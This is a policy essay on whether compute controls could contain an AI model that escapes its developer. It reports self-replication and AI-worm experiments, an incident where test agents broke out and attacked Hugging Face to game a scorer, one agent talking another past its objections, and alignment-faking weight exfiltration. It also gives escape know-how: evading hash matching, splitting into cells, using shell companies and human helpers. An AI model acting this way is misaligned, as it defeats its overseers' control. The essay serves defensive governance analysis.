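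If the computing needed to train a model fell equally fast, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 7.7 × 10^22 after a year. In less than two years it would take fewer than 10^22, and the draft treaty would not require anyone to report the training.

But Roodman measured the cost of running models, which can fall even when training becomes no more efficient. Chips get cheaper, and competition leads sellers to accept lower profits. Developers can even lower the price by using more training compute, because this lets them produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes this to a combination of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms.

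Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, say the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of compute, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the fall came from hardware. If they are comparing compound rates, compute became about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI by 1.5 leaves a fall of between eight- and ninefold from everything else, including competition between sellers.

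Direct estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall in the operations needed to reach a given ability. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, puts the yearly fall at up to 60-fold, although a commenter gave reasons to think this is too high. The table shows how each rate would affect the treaty's limits.

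| Yearly fall | What the figure measures | Operations needed after one year for what now takes 10^24 | Time until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Training compute, lower estimate | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 13-fold | Price of running a model, used here only for illustration | 7.7 × 10^22 | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | Training compute, highest estimate | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

Even at the slowest rate, a training job that needs 10,000 H100s now would in about two years need only 1,000 to finish in the same time. Those chips would fit in a building that satellites can't easily pick out. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold. A regulator might get little warning of another such invention.

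Running a finished model gets easier too. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. A treaty might prevent people for many years from training a dangerous model at home, but not from running one that somebody else had trained.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more laboratories, universities and eventually ordinary computer owners under inspection. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research that makes general AI more capable, so that the limit stays effective for longer. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for inspectors to interview. More seriously, Barnett points out that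 such restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. A laboratory would then only need to run a model it already had, which a cap on training would not cover.

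## What does a model need to keep running outside its developer's control?

A model needs a copy of its weights, enough chips to run them, electricity, a network connection, and money or stolen access to obtain the rest if it is to keep running where its developer cannot stop it. It also needs time to get established before anyone notices.

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication". According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, distinguish a model's ability to copy itself from its inclination to try. Most experiments so far measure ability, because researchers can test it by telling a model to copy itself.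 A high success rate in such a test does not show that the model would copy itself unprompted.

### How many chips?

Memory usually determines the smallest number of chips that can run a model at a useful speed, because the chips have to hold all the weights. The calculation is short:

Memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, but they can round it to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes (GB). A standard AI server has eight chips, and with 80 GB on each it can hold 640 GB. That leaves 140 GB for the text the model is working on and for other software.

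| Size of model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB, 1 chip | 27 GB, 1 chip | 13.5 GB, 1 chip |
| 122 billion parameters | 244 GB, 4 chips | 122 GB, 2 chips | 61 GB, 1 chip |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB, 25 chips | 1,000 GB, 13 chips | 500 GB, 7 chips |

The table gives the fewest 80 GB chips that can hold the weights alone, so a working system may need one or two more. The model sizes in the table are realistic. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, has a trillion parameters. Air and colleagues ran a model with 122 billion parameters and about 119 GB of weights on two H100s. Companies rarely publish the size of their best closed models, and some may well need several servers.

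Training requires far more computation. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed would need about 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for BIS's former control on model weights. An escaped model with one server could therefore keep running, but it could not do much work at once or train a comparable successor from scratch.

Electricity is a minor obstacle at this size. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s implies about one kilowatt per chip, so a server with eight would draw roughly as much as three or four electric kettles. Network speed matters most while the model is being copied. Transferring 500 GB at one gigabit per second would take a little over an hour. After that, the model would mostly send and receive text and commands, which an ordinary office connection can handle.

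### Getting the weights and paying for the chips

A closed model does not normally have access to its own weights. They are stored on the developer's servers, while the model's commands run on a separate computer. To copy its weights elsewhere, the model would have to break into the systems that store them and move a very large file out undetected. An open-weight model does not face this barrier because its weights are already available to download.

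A closed model might also manage without its own weights. Air and colleagues mention "model substitution", in which a capable system gets a different, smaller model to run in its place. The smaller model would have the original's instructions and tools but not all of its ability. It could still do harm even if the closed model's weights were protected.

A model would have to pay for chips unless it stole the use of them. Air and colleagues estimate that renting one A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour and renting two H100s costs $5 to $8. At those rates, a year's rental would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 for one A100 and about $175,000 to $280,000 for a server with eight H100s. A capable model might be able to earn enough for the A100 through freelance programming, or get enough for either through fraud. But it would also need an account and a way to pay, and a careful cloud provider might ask who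 the customer was.

A model that takes over someone else's server avoids paying for it and answering a provider's questions, but it risks being detected, because AI chips are expensive and their owners have good reason to watch for unauthorized use. A model that rented servers and paid on time might attract less attention.

### Copying a complete system

In May 2026 Air and colleagues reported an experiment in which models had to do most of this themselves. Each model started on one computer and was told to break into a second one and set up a working copy there. The copy had to include the weights, the software for running them, and the "harness" (the program that lets a model use tools and run commands). The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests.

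They excluded runs in which the model refused the task. This makes sense in a test of ability, but it raises the success rates considerably for some models:

| Model | Weights it copied | Successes in counted runs | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
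| Claude Opus 4.6 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |

The Qwen models are made by the Chinese company Alibaba and have open weights. The smaller one, with 27 billion parameters, did better than the larger one and ran on a single A100. Because it came from a newer generation, the result suggests that better training can matter more than size.

The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers, where the researchers could not reach their weights, so these models installed a copy of Qwen instead. Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate shows that it could break into a weak machine and set up a large model there. The test did not involve getting Claude's own weights out of Anthropic. Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had succeeded in only 6 per cent of counted runs, so the improvement was still rapid. All these models are now several releases old.

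Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four computers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the 27-billion-parameter model on the first computer one set of instructions. It copied itself to the second, that copy copied itself to the third, and the next copy reached the fourth. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, a little under an hour per copy, without human help. The researchers then stopped it. The test demonstrated that a chain is possible but did not measure a success rate. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent for the first copy to 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third, although each stage used a different target.

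Even a modest success rate at self-copying could produce many copies if nothing else limited them. Suppose every copy tries to copy itself once an hour and a third of the attempts succeed. The number of copies grows by a third each hour, and a single copy becomes about 1,000 within a day.

Outside the laboratory, a model would soon run out of suitable machines. It would have to find servers that were connected to the internet, badly protected and equipped with enough AI chips. In the experiment, Air and colleagues built each target with one easy flaw and none of the usual defences, left login details where an intruder could find them, and told the model which machine to attack. They think finding suitable servers is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

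### A worm that does not need chips everywhere

A second experiment weakens one of those limits. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm directed by an open-weight model. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Older worms carry a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, so defenders can stop them by fixing those weaknesses. The new worm examined each machine and planned its attack for that machine.

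The model needed only one graphics chip. The worm installed another copy of the model on each machine it took over that had a suitable chip. On weaker machines, such as ordinary workstations or connected household devices, it installed only its own software, which sent queries back to a machine that could run the model. An escaped model could act through thousands of computers in the same way while running on only a few.

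Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average it gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. In at least one run it reached a seventh generation, meaning a copy seven steps from the original. It also used published security advisories to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended.

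The researchers had planted known weaknesses throughout the network, so the 61.8 per cent is not an estimate of how far such a worm would spread through a well-run company. They also gave the worm no way to hide, though a criminal probably would. People designed the worm, supplied its tools and launched it, so the experiment is evidence about what a hostile user could build and what small models can do, but not about whether a model would start such a campaign by itself.

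### Would a model try?

Liu and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came closer to testing whether models are inclined to copy themselves. They gave each model the job of keeping an online service available on a group of computers, while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of the service to free resources. They told the model to take "appropriate measures" but did not tell it to copy itself. The researchers recorded whether it set up a separate installation that the shutdowns did not affect.

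In 14 of the 21 configurations tested, no run got that far. In the other seven, between 10 and 70 per cent of runs did, with the highest rate coming from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. Many models only kept adding capacity to the installation that was being shut down.

It is hard to know how much to conclude from this. A human administrator with the same instructions might also have started a backup, and the models had permission to use the system's controls. Creating a second installation inside the same group of computers is also much easier than leaving it. The results do show that a model can copy itself to finish its job, without being told to and without any general desire to survive. The models were already old when the report came out in February 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models would do this.

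Other evidence on whether models are inclined to copy themselves is mixed. Greenblatt and colleagues, cited by Air and colleagues, trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, even though models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Such attempts therefore seem to depend heavily on the situation researchers put a model in.

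Training may be making such situations more common. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses the risk of unauthorised AI systems running inside AI companies, argues that developers reward models for solving problems aggressively, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. A model with a long task has a practical reason to seek more computing power and avoid interruption, whatever the task is. This argument is a reason to expect that models will be inclined to acquire resources, but it can't be used to estimate how often a particular model will act on that inclination.

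AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards, at first listed autonomous replication among the thresholds for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Air and colleagues record these changes without explaining them. A plausible reason is that copying does little harm by itself, so a company may prefer to base its safeguards on what a model could do afterwards, such as attack computer systems. That approach has a weakness, because replication makes every other harmful ability harder to stop.

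### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents got out of a test environment without anyone instructing them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

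METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a service meant for distributing software packages, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

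The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject flags obtained by the wrong method. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

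This motive didn't involve survival or freedom from OpenAI, but the agents acquired several things that an escaped model would need. They found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and eventually ran code on 41 of the company's servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to relay commands. They paid for none of this, and stolen access was enough, at least for a few days.

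The agents differed in their willingness to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that recognised the attack as unethical and declined to take part, and one that dropped its objections after another agent gave it permission. OpenAI later found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in some ExploitGym tests when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but developers often need to test models without those protections, and a thief could remove them.

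The incident was a serious loss of control over what the agents did, but no model escaped in the sense used here. The outside machines relayed the models' commands and stored their files, while the models ran on chips that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them. It shut down the research model's remaining workloads, moved the weights into restricted storage, and ended all training and use of the model by 25 July. OpenAI's account describes no copying of weights to outside computers, and METR reports no lasting escape.

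METR's evidence has limits, however. Its investigation stopped at 13 July, and the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, so outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of that last week. METR also had so much material that it delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in that model's work and could not rule out deliberate deception.

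The agents also had plenty of time. An OpenAI team noticed the improvised messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found an ExploitGym run using the package service in this way, but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after an outage, rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face cut off their access to its systems on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect the activity that led to its full response until 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access.

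That delay is close to the ten-day median that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion. In principle, a defender can spot a model being copied by looking for very large file transfers, unusual use of AI chips or new software for running models. But AI companies move large models between servers every day, and the copies in the Palisade experiment did not all use the same transfer method or settings. At the experiment's pace, a chain with a steady supply of vulnerable servers could make nearly 300 copies in 11 days, even if each copy produced only one more.

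## Which of these instruments could contain such a model?

None of the instruments governments use today could contain an escaped model by itself. Customer checks come closest, because a model that rents chips has to deal with a company that can refuse it. Chips that enforce rules themselves could do more, but the chips now in data centres lack the necessary hardware.

### Four conditions

An instrument can contain an escaped model only if four things are true at the same time:

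- The model has not yet passed the chokepoint, the step at which the instrument can stop it. An export licence is no help once the model is running on the exported chip.
- Someone at the chokepoint will obey the rule.
- The model's activity is large enough for somebody to notice.
- People can act on what they notice faster than the model spreads.

The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable met all of these conditions, though Fable was not trying to escape. Anthropic controlled every copy in use and obeyed the order, everyone knew the service was running, and the company switched it off within hours.

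It is especially hard to make such a model obey by passing a law. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with outsiders, considers agents that copy themselves, obtain compute and evade shutdown. It concludes that nobody could enforce a shutdown on all of them once they were loose, and places the problem at the edge of what rules for deploying agents can address. The organisation that first deployed them might still be answerable for what they did, but a court's fine would not stop the copies.

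The instruments also affect only part of what a model depends on. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Chip controls, location checks and customer checks affect the data centres and the supply of new chips, but not networks or power.

The table applies the four conditions to five situations. "Strong" means the instrument could stop the model in that situation if it worked as intended and covered every relevant chip or company. "Some" means it would noticeably slow the model or limit the number of copies. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried any of the instruments against an escaped model.

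| Where the model runs | Chip controls | Model controls | Procurement bans | Location checks | Customer checks | Enforcing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its developer's servers, without permission | None | Slight | None | None | None | Strong |
| On chips rented under a false identity | Slight | None | None | Slight | Some | Strong |
| On machines taken over from other people | Slight | None | None | Slight | None | Strong |
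| In a hostile state that holds the weights | Some | None | Slight | Slight | Some | Slight |
| Anywhere, after someone publishes the weights | Slight | None | Slight | Slight | Slight | Some |

### On the developer's own servers

A model that runs without permission on its developer's servers has not quite escaped, because the developer could stop it after finding it. Finding it is difficult, because the model could start extra copies of itself under an unused account, or label them as routine jobs, and the electricity bill would hardly change. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, one eight-chip server provides 0.008 per cent of the computing power, far less than the normal error in measuring how busy the chips are.

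Export controls on chips would not stop an American company using its own data centre in America, since it exports nothing. A location check would find every chip where it should be. The developer has no outside customer to investigate. A ban on government purchases would not affect what happens inside the company. An order like the one in June could make a developer suspend a model, but only after somebody had discovered the problem.

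Hardware that restricts what it runs would be much more useful. If each chip ran only jobs with a valid digital signature, a model with full control of the server's software still could not start an unapproved copy of itself. The company would have to keep the signing key somewhere the model could not reach, which is hard when AI agents do much of the company's technical work.

### On rented chips

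A model that rents chips has to open an account and keep paying, so each bill is another chance to cut it off. Most cloud companies would obey an order to cut off a customer and could do it in minutes, but they would first have to know which customer was the model.

Identity checks have been an obstacle for models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that models could already start cloud servers, and that they mainly lacked the ability to pass identity checks, keep a copy running reliably and defeat realistic security. This evidence is more than a year old. Even in 2023, models in METR's tests persuaded people to solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) by claiming to have poor eyesight.

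Proposals for such checks usually concentrate on large customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments require the big cloud companies to identify any customer who uses more than a set amount of compute, log what that customer does, and refuse further compute to anyone they cannot verify. Regulators would inspect the records. This is a sensible way to find someone training a large model, but a single escaped copy could stay well below the limit.

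*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes checking the agent as well as the customer. Every AI agent would have to be registered, and participating companies would demand a credential before selling it compute, paying it or giving it data. If an agent copied itself without registering the copy, the copy would have no valid credential. The paper compares this with Australian rules on registering companies and identifying bank customers. It acknowledges that the protection grows only as more companies adopt the rule, and recommends starting early because unregistered copies would otherwise accumulate. An agent could try to evade the check by posing as a human customer, so companies would also have to check people's identities carefully.

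The other instruments would do little to contain such a model. Chip controls might make servers scarcer in some countries. Investigators could use a chip register to find out who owned a suspicious machine, but a location check would find nothing wrong. Controls on models would be no more effective, partly because BIS removed its classification for weights in November 2026. US rules have long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A model that copied its weights from Virginia to Finland would be doing something similar, but export law punishes people and companies, and the company would be the victim in this case.

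### On other people's machines

If a model breaks into other people's servers, there is no sale, contract or account for a rule to regulate. The owners would usually be glad to cooperate, because they want their machines back, but each has to discover the intrusion separately. Air and colleagues point out that responders cannot contain such an agent at a single point and have to disable every copy.

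Responders could use a chip register to find and warn the owners of AI servers in a region, though its proponents mainly had other uses in mind. The register would not list the ordinary computers that a model running elsewhere might act through.

Ordinary location checks also only produce a report. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a security chip that would use the 5G mobile network to establish an AI chip's location and act on its own if the AI chip were somewhere it should not be. That would save a regulator from sending an inspector after a smuggled chip. It would not help with a hijacked server in Ohio whose chips had never been moved, unless the security chip also checked what the server was running.

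Hardware that did check could stop the model even if the owner noticed nothing, because a model that took over the operating system would still not control the separate security processor. Installing such hardware would be slow, though. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips such as the H100 appear to have some protection against an owner reinstalling older firmware, but this protection is probably not secure enough, so governments might need new chips. The older chips would remain available to an intruding model for years.

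### In a hostile state, or published for everyone

Once a hostile state obtains the weights, model controls can no longer prevent the transfer, and the state has no reason to obey American law. It would probably run the model as a tool at first, so the model would have an operator. If the state then lost control, it would have a strong interest in stopping the model, but it might hide the accident or refuse foreign help.

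Chip controls are more useful against this adversary because their drafters had it in mind. With fewer chips, the state could run fewer copies of the model, and a model that escaped from the state could run fewer copies of itself. Customer checks could stop the state's companies from renting more chips abroad. Enforcement hardware would help only if the state used chips that contained it and could not remove it, and the state would be unlikely to accept that without a treaty. A procurement ban would at least keep other governments from connecting the state's services to their own systems.

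Publication is worse in one respect, because nobody knows who holds the copies. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a 2024 forum post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that a published model able to support itself and evade shutdown would be practically impossible to eradicate. People would share the file over networks with no central server. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough, because someone could download the model and launch it again, or a copy could lie dormant on a private computer.

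An escaped open-weight model might not need to carry its weights with it. In a minority of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the weights were on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there.

Cloud companies would also struggle to recognise the escaped copies, because many legitimate customers would be running the same model. Comparing files by hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would miss any copy with even one changed weight, and the CeSIA post suggests that a model could retrain itself slightly to avoid a match. Hardware that enforces restrictions would have the same difficulty unless it blocked every job that lacked a permit, including harmless ones.

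The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself across four computers is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards, according to Air and colleagues. For hardware enforcement to be complete, governments would therefore also have to cover gaming computers.

### A threshold of 760 chips

The remote-access rule of November 2026 comes closest in current law to limiting rented AI compute. Its threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP equals about 760 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers. One such server can run a compressed model with a trillion parameters. Even if the rule applied to an escaped model, about 95 copies could run in one data centre before anyone needed a licence.

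The hardware for a much larger model would still fall below the threshold. Commenters on the CeSIA post roughly estimated that a model of about 10 trillion parameters could probably run on 20 eight-chip servers with ordinary data-centre connections between them, though the connections would limit its speed. Those 160 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 2.5 million, roughly a fifth of the threshold.

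The rule would also usually not apply to an escaped model, which has no headquarters, because it counts only service to companies based in the listed countries or owned from there. If the model rented servers in the name of an invented Irish company, its use would not count towards the limit, however many chips it used. The licence requirement also depends on "knowledge", as Morrison Foerster explain, and a provider that the model had deceived might well not have it.

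BIS wrote the rule with Chinese companies in mind, so none of this is a drafting error. A limit meant for escaped models would have to be about a hundred times lower and apply to customers from every country. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes much closer. It would require anything above 16 H100s to be in a monitored data centre, which still allows two servers outside one.

Setting the limit at eight chips would affect many start-ups and university laboratories. Monitoring all of their work would be expensive and intrusive, but checking their identities need not be. Banks verify the identity of people who open even small accounts, and cloud companies could do the same for anyone who rents a full AI server.

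### Hours for copying, months for licensing

The legal instruments are also slower than the copying researchers have demonstrated. Air and colleagues' chain took about 54 minutes per copy. The table shows how many copies such a chain could add over other periods, if each new copy made only one more and always had another vulnerable server available.

| Event | Time | Copies added by one chain |
|---|---|---|
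| An owner sends back a chip that BIS has requested | 24 to 48 hours | 27 to 54 |
| A typical company detects an intrusion | 10 days | About 270 |
| A data centre gets a licence to keep serving a restricted customer | 90 days | About 2,400 |

A real model would almost certainly spread more slowly, because suitable servers are hard to find. The legal deadlines also serve other purposes. Avellar and Grunewald set their deadline to expose chips held abroad, so a chip that had been running an escaped model an hour earlier would pass the examination. BIS's rule gives existing business a 90-day grace period.

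Officials can act much faster than this when they know whom to call, as they did with the June order, but they can do little about a model they have not found. Gruetzemacher also warns that some incidents could develop faster than people can decide, which would rule out any instrument that requires an official to read a report and sign an order.

### How the instruments could still help

An instrument can be valuable without stopping every copy. A population of copies shrinks if each copy produces, on average, less than one new copy before someone shuts it down:

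New copies per copy = attempts per day × share that succeed × days until shutdown

Suppose a copy tries to replicate once an hour and succeeds a third of the time, as in the laboratory. It produces eight new copies a day, so defenders would have to find and stop each copy within three hours on average to keep the population from growing. If suitable machines are so rare that a copy finds only one a week, then with the same success rate and ten days until shutdown, each copy produces about 0.48 new ones and the population dies out.

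Making chips harder to obtain helps to contain a model, as does shortening the time until shutdown. Air and colleagues say that only a small share of the servers reachable over the internet have suitable AI chips, although they expect the number to rise as models get smaller and owners install more hardware. Export controls account for only a modest part of this scarcity. Whether a model can break into a server depends mainly on how well the server's owner protects it, and the controls do not prevent sales to careless owners in permitted countries.

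The instruments do more to stop an escaped model from training a stronger successor. If it rented all 760 H100s that fit under the remote-access threshold and ran them at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Better training methods would shorten that time, and the model could improve itself with less computation by adjusting existing weights. But it would still be at a great disadvantage against any AI company working to stop it.

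Concentrated ownership also helps. Five American companies own most of the AI compute in Epoch AI's data, so a government could ask a handful of security teams to search a large part of the world's stock. Commercial success explains most of that concentration, but export controls help to keep large clusters from owners who would not cooperate with such a request.

The rules on Chinese customers also make renting computing power somewhat harder for everyone. BIS now requires data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A shell company set up for an escaped model would have to name an owner who could pass some questioning. This benefit is unintended and probably small, since a provider checking for Chinese ownership may accept any plausible owner from elsewhere.

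### Could governments close the chip supply?

Commenters on the CeSIA post disagreed over whether governments could cut such models off from chips altogether. One thought it would be hard to stop the models from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute, and that they would become easier to detect as more copies ran. This commenter also argued that the models would have far fewer chips than the AI companies, and that a world able to agree on a major slowdown in AI development could also agree to restrict the models' access to compute.

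Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat modelling at METR, thought it might be very hard to shut all of them down, even with a concerted effort. He thought a model with money could recruit people to buy chips in shops, have orders delivered through intermediaries, or get someone to set up a sham AI start-up. It could then install the chips with a hosting company that asked few questions, or in an ordinary office building.

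The model could avoid the police by dividing itself into dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different security arrangements, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Wijk compared this to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have found very difficult to eliminate. He also expected a few countries with lax rules would be enough to undermine strict rules elsewhere. Another participant reported renting three servers with eight H100s each the previous week without any real identity check.

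Wijk agreed that governments could limit the scale of such operations, and he expected escaped models' position to worsen as manufacturers and sellers handled new chips more carefully. He did not claim that escaped models could get 5 per cent of the world's AI chips, or that being able to survive this way would be enough for a model to cause a catastrophe.

The two sides therefore agreed that governments could limit an escaped model to a small share of the world's chips, and disagreed mostly about whether they could get rid of it. Limiting its share would not be enough to contain it. A model shut out of 99.9 per cent of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents could still run about 2,750 copies, at one server each, and could do a lot of damage if it were good at breaking into computer systems.

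Later events support Wijk's view on buying chips. If prosecutors are right about the Super Micro case, a suspicious compliance team could not stop a large smuggling operation, and an escaped model would need only a tiny fraction of the chips involved. The more optimistic participant has a better case on renting chips, because the largest cloud companies could introduce strict checks fairly quickly if governments required them. However, the US government's proposal for such checks appears to have stalled.

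### When people help the model

Most of the steps on Wijk's list need people, whether to buy the chips, accept the deliveries or act as director of the sham company. These helpers may believe in the model's cause, or just want the money and not know who is paying. They have names and bank accounts and fear prison, so laws can influence them even if those laws cannot influence the model. Investigators can also offer a lighter sentence to a helper who reveals where the servers are.

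A human helper solves some of the model's problems, because a real person can pass an identity check, sign a lease and replace a broken chip. Customer checks may then give investigators a name to pursue later without preventing the rental.

Another participant in the forum discussion expected people to be involved from the start. If an agent can earn more than it costs to run, someone can start a company around it and keep the profit. The company would rent more compute as it grew, and the owner might let the agent adapt itself to earn more. A court could order the company to stop, but the company would probably pass a customer check because it would have a real owner, a plausible business and a record of paying its bills.

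If a state helps the model, chip controls and the remote-access rule become much more effective again, because regulators can name the state's companies and addresses. If a country sheltered an escaped model's servers, Washington could also threaten it with the penalties BIS has announced for countries that tolerate evasion, such as import restrictions. That might well persuade a small country that earns money from data centres, but it would have much less effect on a nuclear power that believed the model was giving it an advantage.

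## What could a government do after a model has escaped?

A government could probably stop an escaped model that was still running in a few known places, because the owners of the machines could switch them off. Nobody has found a reliable way to stop one that has spread around the world. The measures studied for that case would mostly do great damage and leave copies of the model behind.

### Stopping a model in one place

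The smallest step is to shut off individual agents. A developer or cloud company can end the program, cancel its passwords and keys, and close the account that pays for it. This takes minutes and harms few other people, but it works only on copies that somebody has found.

If that fails, the operator can disconnect the whole data centre from the network. The model can then no longer copy itself elsewhere, and investigators can still examine the running machines. Cutting the power stops every copy in the building, but it also stops every other customer's work. The weights stay on the disks, so the model could start again when the power returns.

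OpenAI had to take several of these steps in July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in the first hours of 20 July staff disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI then began rebuilding the compromised cluster. Although OpenAI owned the machines and knew what it was looking for, its staff missed a version of the model. By 23 July they had reported shutting down everything that ran on the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that was handling little traffic.

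OpenAI has since changed how it monitors its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and recorded reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The system monitors every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training by trial and reward and during tests in which the model uses tools. This adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored activity uses.

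An hour is far better than the 11 days OpenAI's agents had in July. At the pace of the copying experiment by Air and colleagues, a model could make about one copy in that time. But the hour starts only when the monitoring detects something. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That is encouraging, although it is easier to catch an attack one has already studied. The recorded reasoning may also mislead. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce this risk.

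People still have to decide to stop. In September OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It was also working on a tool to halt tests across the whole company by type of agent or task.

An automatic brake would be of little use against an attack that the monitoring misses, and Anthropic has concentrated on finding out whether its monitoring detects sabotage. Axios reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several releases old. Anthropic tested the monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

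Other companies sell tools that let customers stop AI agents. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. It can stop a single request, one agent or a company's entire account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but it might not stop an agent that uses credentials stolen from somebody else, as OpenAI's agents did.

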